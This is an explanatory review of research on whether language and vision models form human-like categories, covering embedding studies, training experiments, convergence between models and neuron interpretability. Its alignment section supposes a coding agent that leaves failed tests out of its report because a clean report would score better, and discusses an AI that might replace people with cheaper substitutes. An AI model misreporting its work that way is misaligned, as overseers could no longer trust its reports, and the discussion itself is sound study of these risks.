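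One explanation is that post-training makes a model's categories more human, and another is that it teaches the model to answer questions. A base model may continue the text of a question without answering it, which would produce a poor map even if its internal categories were good. Ningyu Xu's results support the second explanation, since they come entirely from base models. They don't rule out the first, because nobody in either study measured the same model's internal structure before and after post-training. Studdiford and colleagues also point out that their evidence is correlational.

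More capable models didn't always categorize more like people. Several open models matched people's judgments better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored far higher on standard tests, and even FastText did notably well. The models agreed with people more about furniture and containers than about animals and food, and more about typical members of a category than about unusual ones.

A training experiment provides evidence about causes. Text prediction penalises a model for expecting "attached" where the writer happened to put "placed", although either word would do. In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) trained nine base models a little further with a penalty that accepts any word from a set of synonyms:

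penalty = −log (sum of the probabilities of all the words in the set)

If a model gives "placed" a probability of 0.3, "attached" 0.15 and "put" 0.05, the ordinary penalty is 1.20, while the new one, which uses their combined probability, is 0.69. Models trained with the new penalty matched human judgments of sentence similarity more closely. Replacing the synonyms with equally large sets of random words didn't produce this gain. The synonyms came from the models themselves, so they added no new information from people. Some of the mismatch between embeddings and human judgments must therefore come from training a model to predict exact words rather than from anything missing in the text.

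### Sight, touch and movement

Early tests of what text conveys about the senses concentrated on colour. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared embeddings of 18 common colour words with a colour space in which distances correspond to the differences people see. Distances between BERT's embeddings matched those in the colour space only weakly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.26. But a simple formula fitted to the embeddings explained much of the variation in the colours' positions, about 76 percentage points more than when the researchers shuffled the colours. BERT had learned how colours are related, but its embeddings mixed this with other information about the words. Warm colours generally matched better than cool ones.

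Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to about 4,442 words and 18 scales in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Seven scales measure properties not tied to a particular sense or action, such as how pleasant something is or how easy it is to imagine. Six measure how strongly people experience it through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measure how much they use parts of the body, such as the hands or mouth. The human ratings came from two large surveys. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

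Because people disagree with one another, the researchers compared each model with individual raters and tested whether it agreed with the raters less than the raters agreed among themselves. The table shows the number of scales on which the researchers found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
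| Senses (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four models did worse as the questions moved closer to the body. The researchers suggest that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, or that people may seldom describe their movements in writing. For example, people rarely write that picking a flower takes a thumb and a finger. GPT-4 did much better than the others, possibly because it had learned from images as well as text, but it also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways. All four models are now several generations old, so the order of difficulty is a better guide to current models than the scores.

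Text can convey quite precise information about perception. In *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, LNU, Pernell and colleagues (2024) asked sighted people, people blind from birth, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge whether someone could see or hear something. The scenarios varied in distance, such as across the street or a block away, and in whether the person glanced or stared. Blind and sighted people gave very similar judgments, and both models' answers correlated highly with those judgments. GPT-4 also took account of size, distance and time as people do. However, both models underestimated how much people can perceive.

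Questions that require picturing a scene are harder for models. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, including whether a person's elbows are higher than their hips when they stand with their hands behind their back. People answered 86% correctly, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, answered 69% correctly. Nearly all the models did much worse on visual questions than on the others, while people scored only slightly lower, with 85% on visual questions and 88% on the rest. Many of the visual questions asked about rotated shapes and the positions of limbs, so they tested spatial reasoning as well as knowledge of how things look.

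### Rating a feature and volunteering it

People can say how strongly justice involves emotion when asked, and they may also mention emotion unprompted when they say what justice brings to mind. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models on both tasks and got very different results.

In the listing task, each model was asked ten times to give four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another language model sorted the responses into four types: senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and associations with other words. For each noun, Chlapanis and colleagues calculated the share of responses in each type, then correlated these shares with the shares from people's responses. The correlation for the best model was only about 0.37. They estimate that the shares from two separate groups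 of people would correlate at about 0.97.

The models listed more associations with other words than people did, and fewer inner states. A person might connect justice with the anger of being cheated, where a model would write "law" or "fairness". Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. The 21 models included recent systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When people re-sorted the responses of one system from each company by hand, the average correlation rose by only 0.014, so the automatic sorting doesn't explain the difference.

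The size of the gap calls for some caution. The human responses were originally to German words, while the models received English translations. Also, 0.97 is the agreement between averages over groups of people, while ten lists from one model may be more like ten lists from the same person. A single person would probably fall well short of 0.97 too. But a second experiment, with 236 other abstract words and a different way of sorting the responses, gave nearly the same result: the best model score was 0.33, against 0.91 for people.

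In the rating task, the same 21 models scored 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, touch, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, against an estimated limit of 0.89, and larger models did better. This fits Qihui Xu's finding that models can rate many features of a concept much as people do. In the rating task, a model is given the feature and only has to rate how strongly it applies. In the listing task, it has to choose which features to mention, and it apparently does so by different standards from people's.

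Chlapanis and colleagues found signs that the information is available inside a model even when it doesn't appear in the output. They took two Gemma models that were about to list properties and used a tool to split the models' internal numbers into separate features. For most of the scales, the best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings. These figures are probably somewhat high, because each feature was chosen as the best match from a pool of candidates.

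The gap resembles the one in blind people who could name the colours of fruits but relied on colour less than sighted people did. For a model, the listing task is closer to ordinary writing, because people who ask it for advice about a dispute seldom tell it to consider how those involved will feel.

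## Training experiments: learners with more, less or no human language

Researchers have compared language models with people on typicality or similarity, but those models all learned from human writing, so a match can't show whether they would have formed the same categories without it. Training two learners that differ only in the language they receive would give stronger evidence. Researchers do much the same when they give some infants a name for a set of toys and others none, but they can withhold language from a network throughout its training.

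Few experiments vary only the amount of human language a network learns from. Networks that learn from more language have usually also learned from more pictures or have more parameters, so what each study held constant matters as much as its result.

### Names in a simulated brain

*Influence of language on perception and concept formation* (Henningsen-Schomers, Garagnani and Pulvermüller, 2023) describes the most tightly controlled experiment, which also used the most artificial learner, a simulation of twelve areas of the human brain, including areas for seeing, moving the hands, hearing and speaking. Connections between simulated neurons grew stronger when the neurons fired together. Lupyan's earlier simulation of how names affect categories used a simple network that learned only two concepts, both concrete.

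Each of the new networks learned ten concepts, with three examples of each. An example was a pattern of active neurons in the visual and hand areas. For a concrete concept such as "hammer", half of these neurons were the same in all three examples. For an abstract concept such as "democracy", no neuron was active in all three, but each pair of examples shared some active neurons. A parliament and a polling station, for instance, might share features that a show of hands lacks.

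The researchers ran each network twice. In one run, every example of a concept came with the same pattern in the hearing and speech areas, which stood for the concept's name. In the other, those areas received random noise. The examples and the number of repetitions were the same in both. The researchers then tested the networks on the examples without any names, so any difference between the runs could come only from training.

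Without names, the networks separated the concrete concepts moderately well but hardly separated the abstract ones. With names, they separated both types about equally well. The table shows how much names changed the distances between the networks' responses in the visual and motor areas furthest from the input.

| Distance between responses to | Concrete concepts | Abstract concepts |
|---|---|---|
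| Examples of different concepts | +147% | +319% |
| Examples of the same concept | −31% | −37% |

A name helps the network form an abstract concept because it accompanies every example. Suppose the three examples of democracy are A, B and C, and call the features shared by each pair AB, AC and BC. Example A activates AB and AC, B activates AB and BC, and C activates AC and BC. Any two of these groups are active together in only one example out of three, but each group is active with the name in two out of three. The network therefore links each group more strongly to the name than to the other groups, which connects the groups through the name. The shared features of hammers always occur together, so the network depends less on a name to link them.

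The 319% probably overstates the benefit. The measure of distance grows when more neurons respond, even if the responses are no more distinct. Two responses of 10 neurons each, with none in common, are √20 (about 4.5) apart, while two such responses of 40 neurons each are √80 (about 8.9) apart. Henningsen-Schomers and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Larger responses wouldn't by themselves bring examples of one concept closer together, so the second row is better evidence that names changed the categories. Abstract concepts have only a small advantage in that row. The result also depends on the assumption that examples of an abstract concept have no feature in common, which the researchers say still needs systematic testing.

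### Sentences, single labels or neither

Other researchers have studied networks that learn from real photographs, where control is harder. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language modulates vision*, compared three vision networks with the same architecture but different amounts of language in their training:

- MoCo learned only from images, by giving similar internal numbers to altered versions of the same picture and different numbers to different pictures.
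- ResNet-50 learned to predict a one-word label for each picture.
- The vision half of CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions.

The more language a network had learned from, the better it matched people's judgments of which objects are alike. The pairs that only MoCo rated as similar tended to look alike, while those that only CLIP rated as similar were related in meaning.

The researchers then compared the networks with activity in the part of the brain that recognises objects, on the underside of the temporal and occipital lobes. For every pair of objects, they measured how much the responses differed in the brain and in the network, then correlated the two sets of differences. In the four sets of brain scans they used, 26 hearing people named pictures aloud, 32 deaf people named the same pictures in sign language, 33 people judged from gray pictures whether fruits and vegetables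 are usually red, and three people looked at 720 kinds of object.

In all four sets, CLIP accounted for part of the brain's pattern that the other two networks did not. ResNet-50 improved on MoCo in three of them. CLIP's advantage was greater in the left half of the brain, which does most language processing in most people. The advantage was about the same for deaf signers as for hearing speakers.

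But the networks shared only their architecture, and much of CLIP's advantage may come from the vast collection of pictures it learned from. Wang and colleagues (2023) had earlier compared a CLIP-style network with one that learned from the same pictures without captions. In that comparison, the benefit of language was smaller and appeared mostly in brain areas that respond to bodies and faces.

A good match with the brain also doesn't prove that language has shaped human vision. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used brain scans of eight people who had looked at 906 photographs without captions. The researchers gave captions for the photographs to language models trained only on text. The embeddings of the best captions predicted activity in the brain areas for faces, bodies and places almost as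 well as vision networks did, and they matched people's judgments of similarity better than networks trained only on images did. CLIP might therefore match the brain because captions describe what is in a picture, which is also what these brain areas respond to.

Chen, Liu and colleagues looked for better evidence in 33 stroke patients, who did the task with gray fruits and vegetables. The strokes had spared the visual region but damaged its connections with language areas to varying degrees. In patients with more damage to the connection with the left angular gyrus, a language area towards the back of the brain, CLIP matched visual activity less well and MoCo matched it better. The correlation between the health of the connection and the match was 0.41 for CLIP and −0.50 for MoCo. Damage to the equivalent connection on the right had no such effect.

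All the patients saw the same pictures, so this result is hard to explain if CLIP matches the brain only because captions describe pictures. It suggests that language areas influence how people process what they see, either while they are looking or through changes in the months after a stroke. However, the researchers examined connections with six language areas and found the effect for only one, and patients with different damage may also differ in other ways. The result also doesn't show how much captions changed CLIP's own categories.

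### Surveys of ready-made networks

In *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025) tested over 200 networks, enough to look for patterns in which ones behave like people. They also tested macaques, American adults and children, and Tsimane' people, who live in the Bolivian Amazon. In each of three tasks, the learner chose which picture matched a sample. The tasks were about similarity in looks and meaning, the regularity of shapes, and relations between things.

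As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices moved further from those of human adults, as the monkeys' did. Yet the networks' internal representations shared some structure with those of every human group. Li and colleagues report that training with language affected how well a network matched people, as did its architecture, its size and the rest of its training, but they give no separate figure for language.

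*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared 86 networks with people learning new categories of natural images. The amount of training data was one of the main influences on how well a network predicted people's choices. Many of the best predictors had also learned from pictures paired with text. When networks trained with language also tend to have more data, a survey of them can't separate the two effects.

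### The same pictures with extra help from language

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, kept the pictures and their labels the same and changed only whether a network got extra guidance from a language model. An ordinary label says that a picture shows a wolf, but not that wolves are more like dogs than buses. The researchers supplied this information by having a language model turn a description of each category into an embedding. They then added a second penalty to training:

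total penalty = labelling penalty + λ × average of (similarity of two pictures − similarity of their descriptions)²

The number λ sets how much the second penalty counts. If the descriptions of wolves and dogs have a similarity of 0.8, but the network gives a picture of a wolf and a picture of a dog a similarity of 0.3, the pair contributes 0.5², or 0.25, to that penalty. Training therefore raises the similarity between the two pictures.

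This guidance raised accuracy on a hard set of small photographs from 59% to 66%, but made almost no difference on an easier set (94.8% against 95.1%). It also made networks rely less on misleading clues. In one test, the training pictures contained many blonde women and many men with other hair colours, but few blonde men or women who weren't blonde. The ordinary network was right about 28% of the women who weren't blonde, compared with 48% for the network with guidance.

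Gowda and colleagues measured accuracy, but not whether the networks' typicality or similarity judgments became more like people's. Even their ordinary network had human labels, so the experiment compares learning from human categories with learning from those categories plus more information about them. It can't show what a network would do without human categories.

Chen, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data*, took the opposite approach and removed parts of a system that had already learned. GPT-4 with vision sorted photographs into 86 everyday categories with 90% accuracy. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the tags people had attached to each photograph online, with the category's name removed, and three examples per category, its accuracy was 70%. A network with vision and no language was about half as accurate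 as the full system, but it was much smaller and had learned from far less data.

Their best-controlled comparison kept the tags and the examples but replaced the category names with invented words, and accuracy fell from 70% to 37%. Given the name "crab", the model could use everything it had learned about crabs, but given an invented name, it had only three examples to go on. The drop shows how much a model depends on the names it has learned, but not that the names created the categories, because the model still knew about crabs and only had to work out which invented word meant them.

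### New names for the same colours

Many models that take in pictures have two parts, one that turns the picture into numbers and a language model that produces words from them, so researchers can change the language model alone. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of InternVL, an open model. All four had the same vision part and training method, but their language models had 1, 2, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The researchers showed each version plain squares in 957 colours and asked it to name each colour.

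The researchers had found 21 English colour names that models from several families all used. These names made up 73% of InternVL's answers with its smallest language model, 60% with the 8-billion-parameter one and 79% with the 14-billion-parameter one. "Brown" fell from 10% of answers with the smallest to 3% with the 8-billion-parameter one. So models can name colours differently even when they process the pictures in the same way.

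This experiment varied the language model's size but not its training text, and the effect didn't grow steadily with size. The names may also have changed without the categories changing. If one person calls a square "light blue" and another calls it "blue", they may still agree about which squares look alike. The researchers would need similarity judgments from each version of the model to tell whether the categories changed too.

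Gomez-Villa and colleagues also questioned models in ten languages. The models shared 22 colour names in Chinese, 21 in English and 13 in Spanish, but only 6 in French, Japanese and Korean. The researchers attribute this to differences in the amount of training data for each language. That is plausible, but a name counted only if every model used it, so one model with weak French could shorten the French list. That list lacks "vert" (green), although green was the colour the models mentioned most often in French. The counts are therefore a poor guide to which colours a model can distinguish in a given language.

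People usually call a terrier a "dog" rather than a "terrier" or an "animal", and Rosch called this middle level of naming the *basic level*. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, asked two open models to describe 28,250 pictures in as few words as possible. Llama 3.2 used the basic-level name in 60% of its answers and Molmo in 52%. Both models used it slightly more for living things than for other objects, as people do. They used it less often when told to answer as an expert (54% and 49%), and human experts also tend to use narrower names in their own field.

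The researchers conclude that the models acquired these habits from human data. This is probably right, since the level at which people name things is partly a habit of speech, but the researchers didn't vary the training. Other features of the test could have produced the drop with experts. The models had to name their profession before describing the picture, and the 30-token limit covered both, so some descriptions may have been cut off before the object's name.

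### Vision and text models that learned separately

If networks that learned from different kinds of data formed the same categories, language could not be the only source of those categories. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* describes a 2024 paper in which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, all at MIT, proposed that as AI models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, whether they learn from text or images. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's prisoners in a cave, who know the outside world only from its shadows. It resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis but is about the internal numbers of actual networks.

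Huh tested five vision models and eleven language models on pictures from Wikipedia with captions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, explain the measure and repeat the test. For each of 1,024 pictures, they find the ten other pictures that a vision model places closest to it. They then find the ten captions that a language model places closest to that picture's caption, and count how many of the same items are on both lists:

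score = (number of items on both lists) / 10, averaged over all the pictures

The score would be 1 if the two models arranged everything identically, and about 0.01 if their arrangements were unrelated. DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, and OpenLlama, a small language model, scored 0.135, which means their lists shared between one and two of ten items on average. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also finds that vision and language models agree on subtle distinctions that match human judgments.

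This favours discovery over inheritance, because DINOv2 had no text to inherit categories from. But the score is a poor measure of how detailed the agreement is. If a collection contains only a few cars, almost any reasonably good model will group them together. With thousands of cars, the vision model may match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one that mentions the same make.

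Koepke and colleagues therefore enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures. The ten-neighbour score for vision and language fell to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When each list of neighbours instead held 1% of the collection, the score for vision and language stayed about the same as the collection grew. The models agreed on broad kinds of thing but not on which members of a kind are most alike. Longer captions helped, but the improvement levelled off at between 100 and 250 words.

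Another of their measures gave a less clear-cut result. They used photographs with category labels to compare how models arrange whole categories and how they arrange the members of each one. For whole categories, the agreement between vision and language models was 0.79, or 84% of the agreement between the two least similar vision models. Within categories, it was 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models. By that standard, agreement between vision and language models falls short by about the same proportion at both levels.

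The 2024 paper also predicted that better language models would match vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues judged ability by tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that this trend had stalled for recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of the problem to Wikipedia's short and often uninformative captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and the match with a vision model was 0.46 with those captions, 0.66 with detailed captions, and still 0.59 after a language model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length.

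With better captions, the best pairs of one vision model and one language model scored above 0.3, while two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues again used collections of 1,024 pictures, so these scores also mostly reflect broad categories.

Predicting the next word may also be an inefficient way to reach the shared arrangement. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if both kinds of data come from one world and each model learns from pairs of examples that are related in the same way in that world. A text model with 109 million parameters, trained along these lines, matched vision better than language models 660 times its size did.

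Human influence affects both sides of these comparisons, since people chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions. Alexei Efros, who co-wrote *Back into Plato's Cave*, told Quanta Magazine that there is a reason people go to art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. The shared broad categories are still evidence of discovery, because DINOv2 was trained without labels for which pictures belonged together.

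### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games or writing about chess. Researchers found human chess concepts inside it, which suggests that players and programs can discover some of the same ideas independently. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) later searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack.

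They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training preferred different moves. For each position, they looked for a direction in AlphaZero's internal numbers that separated the line of play it chose from lines it considered and rejected. They treated each such direction as a possible concept, then applied two tests.

The researchers first tested whether another learner could pick up each candidate concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves and trained it on positions that illustrated the concept. They kept the concept only if this version then did better on new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates.

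The second test was for novelty. The researchers fed AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's responses to AlphaZero's games than to human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A concept that passed is more characteristic of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but people may already have thought of it.

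Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The numbers of correct answers in the table are calculated from the percentages the researchers report.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
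| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. That is encouraging, but the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other strong positions from AlphaZero's games.

One of the concepts was to improve the placement of one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, often on both sides of the board at once. In one puzzle, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which players normally avoid because it exposes the king. A grandmaster missed the plan and, after seeing it, called the pawn's advance "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept at first, but solved two of four new ones later. Another concept, about valuing space over captured pieces, didn't transfer.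 A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training but missed it in another puzzle afterwards.

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero and human players differ mostly in which ideas they treat as relevant to a position. Human players learn rules such as "bring your king to safety", which can keep them from considering a good move. Nobody taught AlphaZero such rules. It is the clearest case here of a learner developing useful categories that people had not given it, although people did invent the game, including its pieces and its definition of winning.

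### The experiment that is still missing

A cleaner test would train copies of one network on the same pictures for the same length of time. One copy would get no language, one would get human captions, and one would get the same captions shuffled among the pictures, to check whether extra input helps even when it doesn't match the picture. Another would get captions in an invented language that sorts things into different categories. It might have one word for dolphins and tuna and another for whales and seals. The researchers would then test, without using words, which things each copy groups together, which members of a group it treats as typical, and which properties it extends to new cases.

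The invented language matters most because human captions often follow divisions that are visible anyway. If a network grouped dolphins with tuna only after learning the invented language, language would have changed its categories. If it kept dolphins with whales, and human captions only made it separate that group more clearly from tuna, language would have sharpened a category the network could find without it.

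The existing results suggest that some categories depend on language more than others. The simulated brain needed names to form categories whose members had no feature in common, whereas for hammers the names mostly sharpened groups it had already begun to form. DINOv2 found broad categories without words. Colour names and the basic level depend more on how people speak, although nobody has yet varied the training text to confirm this.

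Each study supplies part of the design. Henningsen-Schomers and colleagues varied only the names, but they used invented patterns instead of photographs. Wang and colleagues used the same photographs with and without captions, but they measured how well the networks matched brain activity. Gowda and colleagues also used the same photographs throughout, but all their networks learned from human labels.

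None of these experiments tests a model that learns only from text. Researchers can't remove language from such a model's training, but they could change the categories the language uses. For example, they could train two models on copies of the same text that classify one group of animals differently but keep every description of the animals' bodies and behaviour, and everything else, the same. If the models then made different guesses about an animal that neither text mentions, the difference would have come from the writers' categories.

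## Do models think in the categories they have learned? Interpretability and the alignment dispute

A model can label statements honest or dishonest just as people do and still not use that category when it chooses its own words. Suppose a coding agent has run 40 tests on a program and two have failed. If somebody shows it a colleague's report that every test passed, it will label the report dishonest. When it writes its own report, it may mention the failures because hiding them would be dishonest, or only because its training rewarded reports that list failures. Its judgment of the colleague's report doesn't show which explanation is right, and in the second case it might leave the failures out once it predicts that a clean report will score better.

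The difference matters for *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. "Be honest with me" is a useful instruction only if the system has something close to the human category of honesty and acts on it. Researchers disagree about how likely either is.

### Yudkowsky, Wentworth and alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, published a list of his reasons in 2022. One was that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use. He thought that whatever lay behind the numbers in GPT-3, an early OpenAI text model, was very likely "incredibly alien".

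In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Yudkowsky seems to reject. Wentworth reasons that if he rejected it too, he would expect that a powerful AI might have no equivalent of "human" or "obey", or that the translation might be too long to fit inside the system. Nobody could then give it human values or get it to follow instructions as people mean them. If it aimed to keep humans around, it would keep whatever fit its own category of "humans", and it might replace people with something that also fit the category but took fewer resources. Researchers looking inside it would find only loose correlations with human ideas. In such a world, Wentworth would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable.

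Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view of concepts a probability of about 10 to 20%. If natural abstraction basically works, most human concepts have a fairly short translation into the AI's terms, and the technical approaches to alignment become possible again. He admits that the version with no translation at all is a simplification. In the bad case he would expect a long translation, which training would have to convey very precisely.

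In the comments, Yudkowsky gave a more graded view than in his list. He expects noticeable overlap on concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in a model. He expects less overlap on concepts to do with action, and least on what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's own workings. He counts among these human values and *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

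He also guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether current training methods can reliably aim an AI at a suitable concept, even if it has one. He doubts that they can. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect those methods to do so either, and that his hopes rest mostly on other techniques. Both of them therefore distinguish having a concept from being motivated by it.

Another commenter argued against the most extreme view, that an AI might share no concepts with people. Such an AI couldn't learn from human physics books, so it would have to repeat centuries of slow experiments, and it couldn't manipulate people it didn't understand. This is a good argument against total mismatch in any AI that becomes dangerous quickly, but it doesn't rule out a system that understands people well and sorts its own options into different categories.

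### "Electron", "tool" and "easy to understand"

"Electron" is the easiest of the three cases. Electrons behave the same way whoever studies them, and a text model is also trained on thousands of textbooks that explain the concept. The discovery and inheritance views both predict that the model's concept will match the human one, so finding a match does little to settle the dispute.

What counts as a tool depends on what the user can do. A hammer suits somebody with a hand and an arm. A software agent has neither, but it can call a calculator, a search engine or another copy of itself. It will have learned from text that people call hammers tools but rarely call colleagues tools. When it plans its own work, however, it might group together the things it can call in a single step, including the calculator and the copy of itself. It would then have one category for predicting what people say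 and another for acting.

Yudkowsky gives "easy to understand" as an example of a reflective concept. He argues that easiness isn't in the environment and that an AI may have nothing like effort, so it may not have the concept. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, or only by whether it can predict them. He adds that the concept is general enough that he wouldn't be astonished if an AI had it too.

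Training on text weakens this argument considerably, because people often write about effort. Students say where a lecture lost them, and reviewers complain that a manual is impenetrable. To predict what comes after an explanation, a model has to estimate whether the reader followed it. One commenter on Wentworth's essay similarly argues that a system can better predict what people say about their values if it represents what they are trying to describe, just as knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps someone predict students' mistakes. The commenter sees little reason for the system's own values to resemble the ones it represents.

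Text is a worse guide to the model itself. A long contract may take a lawyer a day to read and a model a few seconds, so a model that estimated its own workload from how long people say such work takes would be badly wrong. To decide how long to work on a problem, a model needs some measure of how difficult the problem is for it, which no writer in its training text has described.

The distinction also changes what to expect of human values. People in the discussion called them reflective because much of what humans want concerns their own feelings, and because humans want some control over their own futures. But for an AI that serves people, these are facts about somebody else, and human writing describes them at length. Corrigibility is harder because it requires an AI to recognise when it is resisting correction. A model can learn from text that honest people say what they believe, but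 to be honest itself, it also has to track its own beliefs.

### What researchers can name inside a model

If models use human categories, researchers should be able to find them among the models' internal numbers. Many have looked for them in single *neurons*. In a language model, a neuron computes one number, its activation, from the running list of numbers that represents the text so far. It then multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the running list. If a neuron's fixed list corresponds to "John", the model is more likely to predict "John" when the neuron is active.

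Anthropic (2023) considered neurons a poor unit for human understanding because many respond to things that seem unrelated. The standard example is a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers explained this by *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts together. Many of them turned to studying features instead of neurons. They used *sparse autoencoders*, second networks that rewrite a model's activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

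In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its evidence. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The 2026 paper uses better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, it estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the numbers depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

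That last choice matters because a neuron can be easy to describe without matching a human category. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone can follow how this happened and describe the neuron in a sentence, but English has no word for that set of strings, and nobody sorts phrases that way. So the 90% is not the share of a model's concepts that people also have.

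It is also too easy to describe a neuron after seeing what activates it, since an ingenious reader can find something in common among almost any set of passages. A description should predict cases the reader hasn't seen. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions could do this for neurons in a more recent model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each, and another model then predicted new cases from the description alone.

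Using a neuron's description, this judge could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly lenient, because a description saying that a neuron detects Colorado might pass even if the neuron detects the western United States. The second, harder test relied on the fact that switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. The researchers replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones that a model estimated from the description, and these repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The researchers could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

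The tests support the claim that short descriptions capture much of what these neurons do. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as one that responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model looked like an arbitrary mixture because it was active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John the Evangelist, but in both cases it was adding "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron, the kind that much earlier research relied on, didn't mention the name.

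### What the methods may miss

Researchers can easily dismiss a category as noise if it has no human name, and methods that report concepts in words add to that risk. Shone and Dunlap interpreted what neurons add using the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The J-lens estimates how a change in a layer's activations would affect the model's output, and lists the results as tokens. If no token expressed a category, the lens could at best return the tokens closest to it in meaning.

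Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version of the lens sorts a layer's activity into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readouts, because some positions in a text add noise to the estimate. The new lens is better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Discarding these clusters is sensible when building a tool, but it would be risky when cataloguing a model's concepts, because an unfamiliar concept would be most likely to appear in activity with no good translation.

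The opposite error is to find meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the people's emotions. The paper reviews evidence that several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random and which have therefore learned no categories. One possible reason is that a random network preserves much of the structure already present in the text fed into it.

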